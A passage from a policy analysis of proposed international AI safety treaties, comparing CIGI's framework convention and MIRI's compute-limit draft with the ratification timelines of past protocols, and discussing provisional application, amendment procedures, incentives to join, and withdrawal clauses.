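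The treaty would also regulate cloud computing companies and provide for verification through customs and financial records, remote monitoring and inspections. These duties would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models.

But Scholefield and colleagues would leave the AI safety institutes to set the threshold later, revise it and decide how to calculate a model's computing power. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the computing power used for a model's initial training or also the computing power used to improve and run it. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company used 8 × 10²⁴ for initial training and another 4 × 10²⁴ for improvements. The treaty would cover the model only if the improvements counted.

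The institutes would also have wide discretion to decide when to test and whether a risk is unacceptable. A government would know from the start that its companies faced audits and a possible pause, but not which companies or how much danger would trigger a pause.

MIRI's draft is much more precise. Scher and colleagues include these limits in the text:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, the limit on further training is 10²³.
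- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Each state has 120 days from entry into force to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

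Scher and colleagues calculate that someone using 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need around two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster would therefore be an impractical way to break the ban.

Even so, Scher and colleagues call the figures guesses that need more study. They leave the precise definition of an AI chip and many monitoring methods to annexes not yet written. A technical body would choose the verification methods, keep a list of permitted training techniques, and set the boundary between prohibited research and research that states need only monitor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for leaving such details out of the main text. It requires inspections, but each country works out the specifics with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

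The draft also has an unusually fast way to change its limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a training threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

This procedure would address much of the worry about outdated treaties. However, parties outside the council would be bound by changes they couldn't vote on, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions. Many governments would find this hard to accept, especially after hearing that AI decisions should be globally representative. A protocol is slower, but it binds only the states that consent to it.

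Like CIGI's, both proposals therefore leave important matters for later. The chief difference is that they set the main duties in the first treaty and let a standing body adjust the details, while CIGI's would set the principles and leave the duties to another treaty.

Supporters of a detailed first treaty still face the political obstacles that make deferring the details attractive. Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their agreement, and they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk.

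### Would a patchwork do instead?

Klein and Patrick doubt that any single institution or treaty will govern AI. They expect a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions and agreements with no one in overall charge. AI raises many separate problems, which call for different participants. The UN might suit broad principles, a small coalition could move faster on export controls, and technical standards require companies to take part. A regime complex can also begin with voluntary codes and declarations. Klein and Patrick wrote in March 2024 that negotiating binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

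Informal groups can have considerable power. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 as an informal arrangement to fight money laundering. Banks tend to cut back their business with countries on its blacklist, which gives governments a strong reason to follow its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar body could rate countries' AI rules and discourage companies from investing where the rules are lax.

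Klein and Patrick acknowledge that a patchwork of institutions can leave gaps, duplicate work and make it hard to hold governments accountable. It can also encourage rivalry, since a country that dislikes one body can set up another. If Western countries formed an exclusive group to set AI standards, for example, the BRICS countries might form their own. To limit these problems, Klein and Patrick want governments to negotiate shared principles from the outset.

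None of this rules out a framework convention. One of Klein and Patrick's main examples of a regime complex is climate change, which is governed by the UN climate convention alongside development banks, funds, scientific bodies and networks of cities. They also expect that some commitments on AI may eventually become binding law. If they are right, a convention is unlikely to achieve Villalobos and Maas's hope of bringing AI governance under one regime, but it could still be a useful part of a larger system.

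The point about timing is harder to answer, because CIGI wants a treaty quickly, and its plan fails by that standard if binding agreements are out of reach for years. But Klein and Patrick make this claim about many issues, not all, and great-power rivalry is a bigger obstacle to inspections than to general principles. A convention that required very little might still be possible.

A General Assembly declaration of principles on AI would be even easier to adopt than such a convention, because it needs no ratification. Klein and Patrick suggest one, which might prepare the way for later treaties as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. CIGI's parent convention consists mostly of principles, so a declaration could state many of them sooner. The convention would add a permanent Conference and a legal basis for protocols, which are useful but perhaps not worth waiting years for ratification.

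The patchwork argument is therefore most damaging to a thin convention. It is weaker against a hybrid one, because specific treaty duties, unlike a voluntary code, would bind later governments unless they withdrew.

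## How long do protocols take, and what can shorten the wait?

CIGI's convention would leave nearly every duty to protocols, so its value depends heavily on how soon a protocol binds anyone. That wait has varied widely under past framework conventions. Villalobos and Maas count about 11 and 22 years for the two main agreements under the climate convention, 10 and 21 years for the two under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and four months under the ozone convention.

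### The record

Those figures run from the day a parent convention entered into force to the day its protocol did, so a protocol looks fast if its parent was slow. UNEP's *Status of the 1985 Vienna Convention* (1990) reports that the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and that the Montreal Protocol followed just over three months later. A government that wants to know how long it would wait for specific rules should start counting when states adopt the parent convention.

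The table divides the wait into the years until states adopted the protocol and the years until it entered into force. The United Nations keeps the official record for Kyoto and has published a history of its organized crime treaties. The biodiversity dates are in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, from the Convention on Biological Diversity, and *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The Paris Agreement does the same job as a protocol, though it isn't called one.

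| Protocol or agreement | Parent convention adopted (in force) | Protocol adopted | Protocol in force | Years until adoption | Years from adoption to force | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (climate) | 9 May 1992 (21 Mar 1994) | 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Feb 2005 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Paris (climate) | 9 May 1992 (21 Mar 1994) | 12 Dec 2015 | 4 Nov 2016 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 24.5 |
| Cartagena (biodiversity) | 22 May 1992 (29 Dec 1993) | 29 Jan 2000 | 11 Sep 2003 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
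| Nagoya (biodiversity) | 22 May 1992 (29 Dec 1993) | 29 Oct 2010 | 12 Oct 2014 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 22.4 |
| Montreal (ozone) | 22 Mar 1985 (22 Sep 1988) | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Illicit trade (tobacco) | 21 May 2003 (27 Feb 2005) | 12 Nov 2012 | 25 Sep 2018 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| Human trafficking (organized crime) | 15 Nov 2000 (29 Sep 2003) | 15 Nov 2000 | 25 Dec 2003 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
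| Migrant smuggling (organized crime) | 15 Nov 2000 (29 Sep 2003) | 15 Nov 2000 | 28 Jan 2004 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Firearms (organized crime) | 15 Nov 2000 (29 Sep 2003) | 31 May 2001 | 3 Jul 2005 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

Four of the nine protocols took less than five years in total, and the other five took more than eleven. In most of the slow cases, the longer part of the wait came before adoption.

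For much of that time, however, nobody was negotiating. In April 1995 the climate parties agreed to start the talks that led to Kyoto, and they finished 32 months later. They launched the Paris talks in December 2011 and finished four years later. The 23.6 years before Paris mostly reflect how long governments took to want another agreement after Kyoto. Nagoya also followed an earlier protocol. The longest totals are therefore a poor guide to how long states would wait for a first protocol on AI safety.

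The time between adoption and entry into force may be a better guide, because every protocol has to go through this wait. It ranges from 0.9 to 7.2 years, with a median of 3.6. Even if states adopted an AI convention and a safety protocol at the same time, they could still expect to wait three or four years for the protocol to bind its first parties.

The table covers only nine protocols under five conventions, chosen because they are famous. They deal with pollution, wildlife, smoking and crime, and none required a great power to give up a technology it considered decisive in a contest with a rival. The table also leaves out protocols that have not entered into force, such as the Basel liability protocol, adopted in 1999, and including them would make the record look worse.

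### Why some were fast

Work on an ozone protocol began before the parent convention was finished. When governments adopted the convention in 1985, they couldn't agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved, but they asked UNEP to continue the talks and aim for a protocol by 1987. The subject was also narrow, since a fairly small number of companies made CFCs. The first version of the protocol asked industrial countries to halve their CFC use over about a decade, which gave those companies time to develop substitutes.

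The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* recounts that when the talks began, people were still debating whether nature or industrial chemicals had caused the ozone hole. Governments nevertheless moved fairly quickly from asking for more research to asking for precautionary rules. This is encouraging for AI, where the evidence on the worst risks is also incomplete, but ozone negotiators could point to a measurable hole in the atmosphere.

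The protocol also set a target date for entry into force, 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption, had ratified by then. By mid-November 1988, sixteen states had ratified, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. UNEP records eight more ratifications or approvals on 16 December, from the European Community and seven of its members. Europe used a large share of the world's CFCs, so these probably took the total past two thirds about two weeks before the target date.

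Kyoto had a similar double condition, but the result was very different. The protocol needed 55 parties, including enough developed countries to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United Nations record shows that the United States signed in 1998 and never ratified. The United States had produced about 36 percent of the group's 1990 emissions, and Russia about 17 percent. Without the United States, the total could not reach 55 percent unless Russia ratified, so the other parties had to wait. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later.

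The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2015) has almost the same condition, except that it counts global greenhouse gas emissions. Governments met this condition on 5 October 2016, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), less than ten months after adopting the text. They probably moved this quickly mainly because the agreement lets each government choose its own target and doesn't legally require it to reach that target. The American president could join without a Senate vote. Governments also wanted to finish before the American election that November.

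Countries ratified the Paris Agreement quickly partly because it required less of them than the Kyoto Protocol did. An AI safety protocol that let each state set its own limits might also enter into force within a year, but CIGI's suggested protocol is much closer to Kyoto because it sets common standards that every party must enforce.

### The organized crime precedent

In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the climate convention and the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime as two examples of framework conventions. The crime convention is the better precedent for their plan because states adopted it on the same day as two of its protocols.

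The negotiations took a long time to start. In November 1994, a ministerial conference in Naples asked governments for their views on a possible treaty. In April 1996, some governments still doubted that one was attainable. Poland circulated a draft framework convention that September, and over the next two years an expert group worked through options for the treaty's contents. By the time the General Assembly created a drafting committee in December 1998, an informal meeting in Buenos Aires had already produced a consolidated draft.

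The committee then worked quickly. It met in Vienna six times in 1999 and five times in 2000, usually for about two weeks. Argentina and the United States submitted a draft protocol on trafficking in women and children, Austria and Italy submitted one on smuggling migrants, and Canada submitted one on firearms. Because the same delegates negotiated the convention and the protocols, they could check each protocol against the convention while both were still open to change.

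In December 1999 the General Assembly told the committee to finish within a year and arranged a signing conference in Palermo. The committee approved the convention in July 2000 and the trafficking and smuggling protocols in October. The Assembly adopted all three on 15 November, a month before the conference. Delegates hadn't finished the firearms protocol by then, and states adopted it the following May. The United Nations counts 249 committee meetings, including those of a final session in 2004 on rules of procedure.

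Adoption came 23 months after the committee was created. Each treaty then needed forty ratifications. The convention received its fortieth on 1 July 2003, according to the United Nations' *UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime to Enter into Force* (2003), and the trafficking protocol entered into force that December. The first protocol therefore became binding five years after the committee's creation and about nine years after Naples.

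This is good evidence that one committee can negotiate a convention and several protocols at once, and that a deadline helps. The difficulty of the firearms negotiations delayed only the firearms protocol, because the others didn't depend on it. Similarly, if AI negotiators got stuck on military systems, they could still adopt a safety protocol, provided it didn't depend on the military one.

But the organized crime convention is very different from the one in CIGI's outline. Although Poland may have proposed a framework convention, the committee wrote a detailed treaty that could stand on its own. Its 41 articles require parties to criminalize taking part in an organized criminal group, laundering money and engaging in corruption, to prosecute offenders, and to be able to seize the proceeds. The United Nations' *Corruption Convention Talks to Resume on Monday* (2003) includes a description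 of it as "a convention with teeth", with new rules on extradition and joint investigations.

That made the protocols much easier to write, because the convention already contained the rules on extradition, legal assistance and confiscation, and the protocols could apply those rules to the crimes they added. The trafficking protocol has only twenty articles. CIGI's plan would reverse this, with a short convention and a safety protocol that would have to create five new bodies as well as the duties themselves. That protocol would be harder to negotiate than the convention, so it would probably take longer than the organized crime timetable suggests.

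The subject was also easier in some ways. Most governments already had laws against smuggling and money laundering, and a country that prosecutes traffickers doesn't fall behind a rival that lets them go. Negotiators could borrow wording from a 1988 UN treaty on drug trafficking. They also postponed the contentious question of how countries would review each other's compliance, and the parties didn't set up a mechanism for this until 2018. An AI safety treaty could hardly wait that long, because each side would want to know from the start whether the other was cheating.

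### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Joint adoption removes the delay between the two texts, but governments still have to ratify them. Provisional application can address that wait, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. A state can normally stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join.

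Governments finished the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 and began applying it provisionally in January 1948. It never formally entered into force, but it remained the main set of world trade rules until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

However, governments had to follow many of the agreement's rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, because most had not yet asked their legislatures to change those laws. The same limit would apply to an AI protocol. A government could probably start sharing information about serious incidents on the day it signed, but it could not start refusing licences to AI companies if its parliament had never passed a licensing law.

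CIGI's outline doesn't mention provisional application, which is a little surprising in a plan designed for speed. Negotiators could add it in a sentence, perhaps limited to reporting, scientific assessment and preparations for the new bodies. This would let the scientific commission start work several years earlier.

### Changing the rules without another treaty

Once a protocol is in force, its parties may need to tighten it faster than a new round of ratifications would allow. The best-known solution is the Montreal Protocol's "adjustments", which are decisions the parties make at their meetings to change the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers.

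The treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, sets out the procedure. The secretariat must send out a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision then binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that it normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

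In practice, adjustments take effect in less than a year. The parties adopted a set of them on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both this method and the ordinary one. They adjusted the limits on chemicals already covered, including an earlier end to CFC production in industrial countries, and those changes applied to every party ten months later, from 22 September 1993. They also adopted an amendment to bring new chemicals under control, which needed ratification. It entered into force almost nineteen months after the meeting, on 14 June 1994, as the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records, and only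 for the states that had accepted it.

Copenhagen also shows which changes the parties can make by decision and which need an amendment. A party to the Montreal Protocol accepts that the others may tighten the protocol's existing limits, but not that they may bind it to limits on new substances. For AI, the parties might lower a threshold for training compute by decision, while a rule on a different activity, such as running existing models, would need an amendment. Drafters would have to decide which changes required an amendment, and companies would have reason to argue that the next restriction did.

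The AI drafts rely on this device more than any other. CIGI's outline would let a council set the risk tiers and handle amendments to the safety protocol, but it has no equivalent of Montreal's notice period or voting rule. MIRI's draft is faster still, since the head of its technical body could change a training limit at once, subject to approval within thirty days. Villalobos and Maas would let the Conference of the Parties develop a basic verification system, possibly without a protocol.

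### Binding a state unless it objects

Another method is to treat silence as consent. Governments agree on a change and set a date for it to take effect. A state can stay out by objecting before the deadline; otherwise, it accepts the change. This helps because states often fail to ratify technical amendments through neglect rather than opposition.

The main treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, has worked this way since its 1974 version. An earlier version required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, which could take many years. Now a technical amendment goes ahead unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce a security code for ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it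 entered into force in July 2004, less than nineteen months later.

CIGI's outline contains no rule of this kind. In MIRI's procedure, silence has the opposite effect, because an emergency change would end after thirty days if the council stayed silent. For routine updates, such as a list of approved capability tests, governments might accept the shipping rule more readily than a binding vote, since a country that objected would not have to follow the new rule. But the update would achieve very little if the country with the most dangerous AI projects objected.

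Only joint adoption and provisional application would shorten the wait for CIGI's first protocol. Adjustments and silent consent cannot bring about the first binding rule any sooner, because they work only once a treaty is in force.

### Compared with the pace of AI

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its AI agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. None of the nine protocols went from adoption to entry into force in the seven months it took that rate to double. The trafficking protocol had the shortest total wait, at 37 months.

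A delay of that length could undermine a technical rule before it took effect. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, after 3.1 years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The protocol would need a way to lower its compute threshold both before and after it takes effect.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and the first protocol "as soon as possible" and to improve them incrementally. They accept that governments may have to act before fully understanding the risks. If governments created a drafting committee in December 2026 and kept to the organized crime timetable, they would adopt both texts in late 2028, and the protocol would bind its first parties at the end of 2031. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota's shortest timeline for superintelligence is right,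 even adoption in late 2028 might be too late.

Treaties can be negotiated and take effect much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents exactly five months later, and it entered into force on 27 October. It needed only three states' consent to take effect, and it required little beyond prompt information about accidents that could affect other countries. Negotiators could also work from guidelines on the subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

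An AI accident might produce the same urgency, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues worry that governments in a crisis would adopt badly designed measures. A prepared text would reduce that danger. After Chernobyl, negotiators had guidelines to turn into articles, but negotiators using CIGI's outline would still have to write the treaty.

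## Who must join, and what binds states that stay out or leave?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt the Protocol on AI Safety first, but they think it should "eventually apply universally". They want to ensure that no country builds a system that puts the rest of humanity at unacceptable risk. The core group would normally have to persuade every remaining country to agree before the rules could apply universally.

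Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of customary law, so this principle also protects countries that never joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

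A state can be bound without its consent in two ways, but neither would reliably bind a leading AI state. A treaty rule can become customary law if states generally follow it and regard it as legally required. This usually takes years, and a state that objects persistently from the beginning is generally exempt. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could similarly impose CIGI's prohibition on unacceptably dangerous AI, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

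The choice of core group matters a great deal, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't say who should be in it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that only countries with much weaker AI capabilities stay out. A group without China or the United States might agree sooner, but it would leave at least one of the two leading developers unrestricted.

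### One leading state stays out

Every leading AI country except one could join CIGI's protocol, leaving outside it a country with large data centres and several companies that can train the most powerful models.

Licensing would still work among the convention's members if a state were outside it. Members could also bar that state's companies from selling unlicensed models to members' citizens, because the licensing rule covers use as well as development. They could not control a model that one of those companies used only in its own country.

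Limits on computing power would work to some extent. Members could stop exporting AI chips to the outsider, though trade agreements might complicate this. The outsider would probably fall behind if it depended on imported chips, but if it designed the best chips itself, a trade war could hurt the members more than the outsider. An export ban also would not affect chips the outsider already has, and smuggled chips could be in use quite soon. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

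If one state stayed out of the protocol, the worldwide prohibition would fail, because that state could legally build a system banned everywhere else. Inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres, and the adjudicator would normally need its consent to hear a case against it.

The members' restraint could still reduce the risk. If five countries each ran a project with an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 4.9 percent a year. If four of them stopped and the fifth carried on as before, it would fall to 1 percent. But the fifth country might take more risks because it saw a chance to dominate, or fewer because nobody was close behind, and it is hard to know which is more likely.

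The joint laboratory would also suffer if a leading state were outside the convention. The laboratory is meant to remove competition from the riskiest work, but it would then have a competitor itself, and the council would be tempted to approve systems it would otherwise reject.

The prohibition and the laboratory therefore require every country that can build the most dangerous systems to join. Other countries aren't needed at first, but a state with no AI industry could become important if a developer moved there to escape the rules.

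### Joining the convention first

Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, which could slow down a core group considerably.

Each member of the group would have to ratify two treaties, the convention and the safety protocol. In the United States, each would normally need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. Senators who liked the protocol might block the convention because they disliked its language on sharing AI's benefits, which would keep the country out of both.

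The core group would also have to wait for other countries, because a closed protocol normally can't take effect before its parent convention. If the convention needed fifty ratifications and the group had six members, 44 other governments would have to ratify it first, many of them with no AI companies to regulate and little reason to hurry. Negotiators could avoid this delay by requiring only a few ratifications for the convention to take effect.

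If the Conference of the Parties adopted protocols by consensus, a country with no intention of joining the safety protocol could block it. The core group could then make its own treaty, but that would be the piecemeal approach that a framework convention is supposed to replace.

Treaty law allows a protocol to admit states that have not joined its parent convention. The United States, for example, belongs to the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks but has never joined the law of the sea convention, which that agreement implements. A similar arrangement for AI would let a leading state accept safety rules without the rest of CIGI's package. But that state would have less reason to join the convention, where poorer countries hope to negotiate a share of the benefits.

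### What would make a state join?

If other countries prevent an AI catastrophe, a country that did nothing is safer too. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, calls such benefits non-excludable, because members can't keep them from non-members. Tariff cuts are excludable, since a government can lower tariffs for treaty partners and keep them high for everyone else. An AI safety treaty mostly produces non-excludable benefits, which gives states a reason to let others bear the burden. The usual remedy is to add benefits that only members receive.

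Villalobos and Maas would do this with market access and some of AI's benefits. They think market access could influence even countries that never join, much as foreign companies often follow European Union rules to sell there. Technical help is another possibility. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons support their members' peaceful use of the technology. CIGI's proposed agency could help more modestly, by licensing AI companies in countries without a regulator.

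Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that assistance provisions substantially increased participation in treaties, and that dispute settlement provisions tended to increase it too. Specific duties reduced participation, while monitoring and enforcement did not. The monitoring finding is encouraging for CIGI's verification plans, but the study covered environmental treaties, and inspecting a chemical plant for pollution is much less sensitive than inspecting a military data centre.

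The Montreal Protocol used both rewards and penalties to get countries to join. Its parties banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had wanted financial help, so the fund was probably important to their decisions.

A state that would lose a lot by joining may need a better offer than the others. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal is wasteful because the burden of compliance differs between states. Separate deals can match each state's burden but take more negotiating. The extra negotiating seems manageable because there are only a few leading AI states.

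The main objection to using AI's benefits as an incentive to join is that it would punish poorer states for staying out. A country that relies on imported AI to diagnose disease or teach children might have to accept rules written by the core group, even though it contributes almost nothing to the danger. The incentive would be weakest for countries with their own AI companies, whose membership matters most, because they can manage without the treaty's benefits.

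The incentive also conflicts with CIGI's reasoning. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity is probably a moral and political imperative, because the most severe risks affect everyone equally. People whose governments refuse to join face the same risks.

Supporters can fairly reply that a country without advanced AI developers would give up little by joining, especially if richer members paid for its regulator. But that doesn't justify withholding medical software from a country that refuses. A better condition would cover only large supplies of advanced chips, which a government or company needs to build a dangerous system. This restriction would affect few hospitals or schools.

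### Do more members mean weaker duties?

Political scientists often assume that a treaty can be broad, with many members, or deep, with demanding duties, but not both. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning with a model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Eleven states share a body of water, and those that join the treaty vote on one pollution limit for all members. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit that the sixth greenest state prefers. If only the five greenest join, they adopt the stricter limit that the third greenest prefers, so leaving out the reluctant states makes the treaty deeper.

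This result depends on everyone having the same limit. Gilligan's model lets each state have its own, and the trade-off disappears. Each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero. In symbols, state *i* receives

−(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² − Σ *xⱼ*²

where *xᵢ* is its own pollution, *zᵢ* is the level it prefers, and the sum covers the pollution of all the other states. One state proposes a treaty with a limit for each member. The invited states accept or refuse, and if any of them refuses, bargaining starts again.

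In Gilligan's numerical example, four states prefer a level of 1 for themselves and a fifth, more reluctant state prefers 2.

| Arrangement | State 1 (proposer) | States 2 to 4 (each) | State 5 (reluctant) | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, but states 2 to 4 value this enough to accept much deeper cuts of their own. Only the proposer pollutes more than it would in the smaller treaty, and the increase is slight.

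The trade-off reappears when all members must adopt an identical policy. Gilligan's example is European monetary union, where every member shares one money supply and governments debated whether to admit only a "hard core" of countries first.

CIGI's prohibition is closer to the monetary union than to the pollution treaty, because it would apply to every party in the same way. Negotiators could in theory give a reluctant AI power a higher limit than everyone else, but a single system built under that limit might be enough to cause a catastrophic loss of control. In Gilligan's model, by contrast, the harm from each state adds up, so a partial cut by one state still helps. Different duties for different states would work much better for funding, reporting and the sharing of benefits.

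The model also rules out free-riding by assumption. In the example, state 5 would be slightly better off if the other four made a treaty without it, but its refusal blocks the treaty for everyone. CIGI's core group would have no such protection. Negotiators could add it by requiring every leading AI state to ratify the protocol before it took effect, but then any one of them could hold it up, as Russia was able to do with Kyoto.

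Villalobos and Maas cite Gilligan's article when they recommend a hybrid convention. The article supports that recommendation only indirectly, because Gilligan's result depends on different states having different duties, while a hybrid convention is more detailed on some issues than on others.

Later research is mixed. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a group of states makes its first trade agreement, because a large group has more varied preferences. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements. An AI convention would be a first agreement, which is a reason to start with a small group of states.

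*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small initial coalition can become large over time. The model also favours broad, shallow and short-lived agreements over narrow, deep and lasting ones. That may be good advice for climate change, where countries can make up for some lost time with larger cuts later, but it is riskier for AI if one uncontrolled system could do permanent damage.

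### Leaving

Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't mention withdrawal in CIGI's convention, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a party might have no right to leave. MIRI's draft has an article on withdrawal.

A state might also want to leave the safety protocol but stay in the parent convention, as Canada did with the climate treaties when it gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Under CIGI's plan, a state that did this would escape nearly all its duties and keep its seat at the Conference.

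In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks when a treaty limit on the computing power used to train AI should end, and surveys earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. These agreements mainly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal, and none sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

Finke recommends a five-year limit that applies from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

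Finke's proposal reverses the order of a typical framework convention by imposing the limits first and having the parties negotiate the way out later. AI development would be restricted while governments negotiated, but a government opposed to the limits could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of the parties could be enough, which would help only if the subset excluded that government.

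CIGI's protocol would ban the most dangerous systems until better controls reduced the risk, with no fixed end date. A government that thought the council was being too cautious could not count on the ban expiring and would have no clear right to leave.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, in case a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which that country could build a large data centre. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

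Without such a clause, a party could still try to invoke the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely case would be an outsider coming close to overtaking the members. But the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and they would probably have discussed this one at length.

Supporters and opponents of exit clauses can both cite past withdrawals. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against what it called rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and many parties still don't recognise its departure. Finke cites such disputes, along with the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, as reasons to omit an exit clause where possible. The naval treaty is weak support because it let any party end it with two years' notice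 after a minimum term, as Japan did.

A state can also stop cooperating without leaving. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia had already halted inspections, but said it would keep to the warhead limits. Losing inspections would seriously weaken an AI treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

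Four months' notice seems too short if the state leaving is a leading AI power. It might already have the data centres and need only permission to use them fully. It could prepare a large training run, give notice and start four months later. The other parties could give notice too, but they would be less prepared. Longer notice would give them more time to react or to persuade the government to stay, though it would also keep them bound for longer if an outsider caught up.

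If a leading state left, the treaty would continue for everyone else. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the text provides otherwise. The remaining parties would still have to obey the prohibition while their most dangerous competitor ignored it. Negotiators could add a clause suspending the limits if a leading AI state left, but that state could then free every other country from them by leaving.

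## Have governments taken up the idea?

States have negotiated one framework convention on AI, through the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force in December 2026. During 2026 some governments began talking about a global convention at the United Nations, but there is no sign that formal negotiations have started.

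### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The convention's aim is to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains many more up-front duties than CIGI's parent convention. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must:

- have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing before first use where appropriate
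- make sure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority
- assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law
- set up or choose an independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance
- report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that

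The duties to report and to have an oversight body are fairly firm, because anyone can check whether the report and the body exist. Other duties are much weaker. Many clauses require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose laws already cover the subject may not have to change anything. The clause on bans only requires a government to consider them. A government that considered banning live facial recognition but decided to keep using it would probably have complied.

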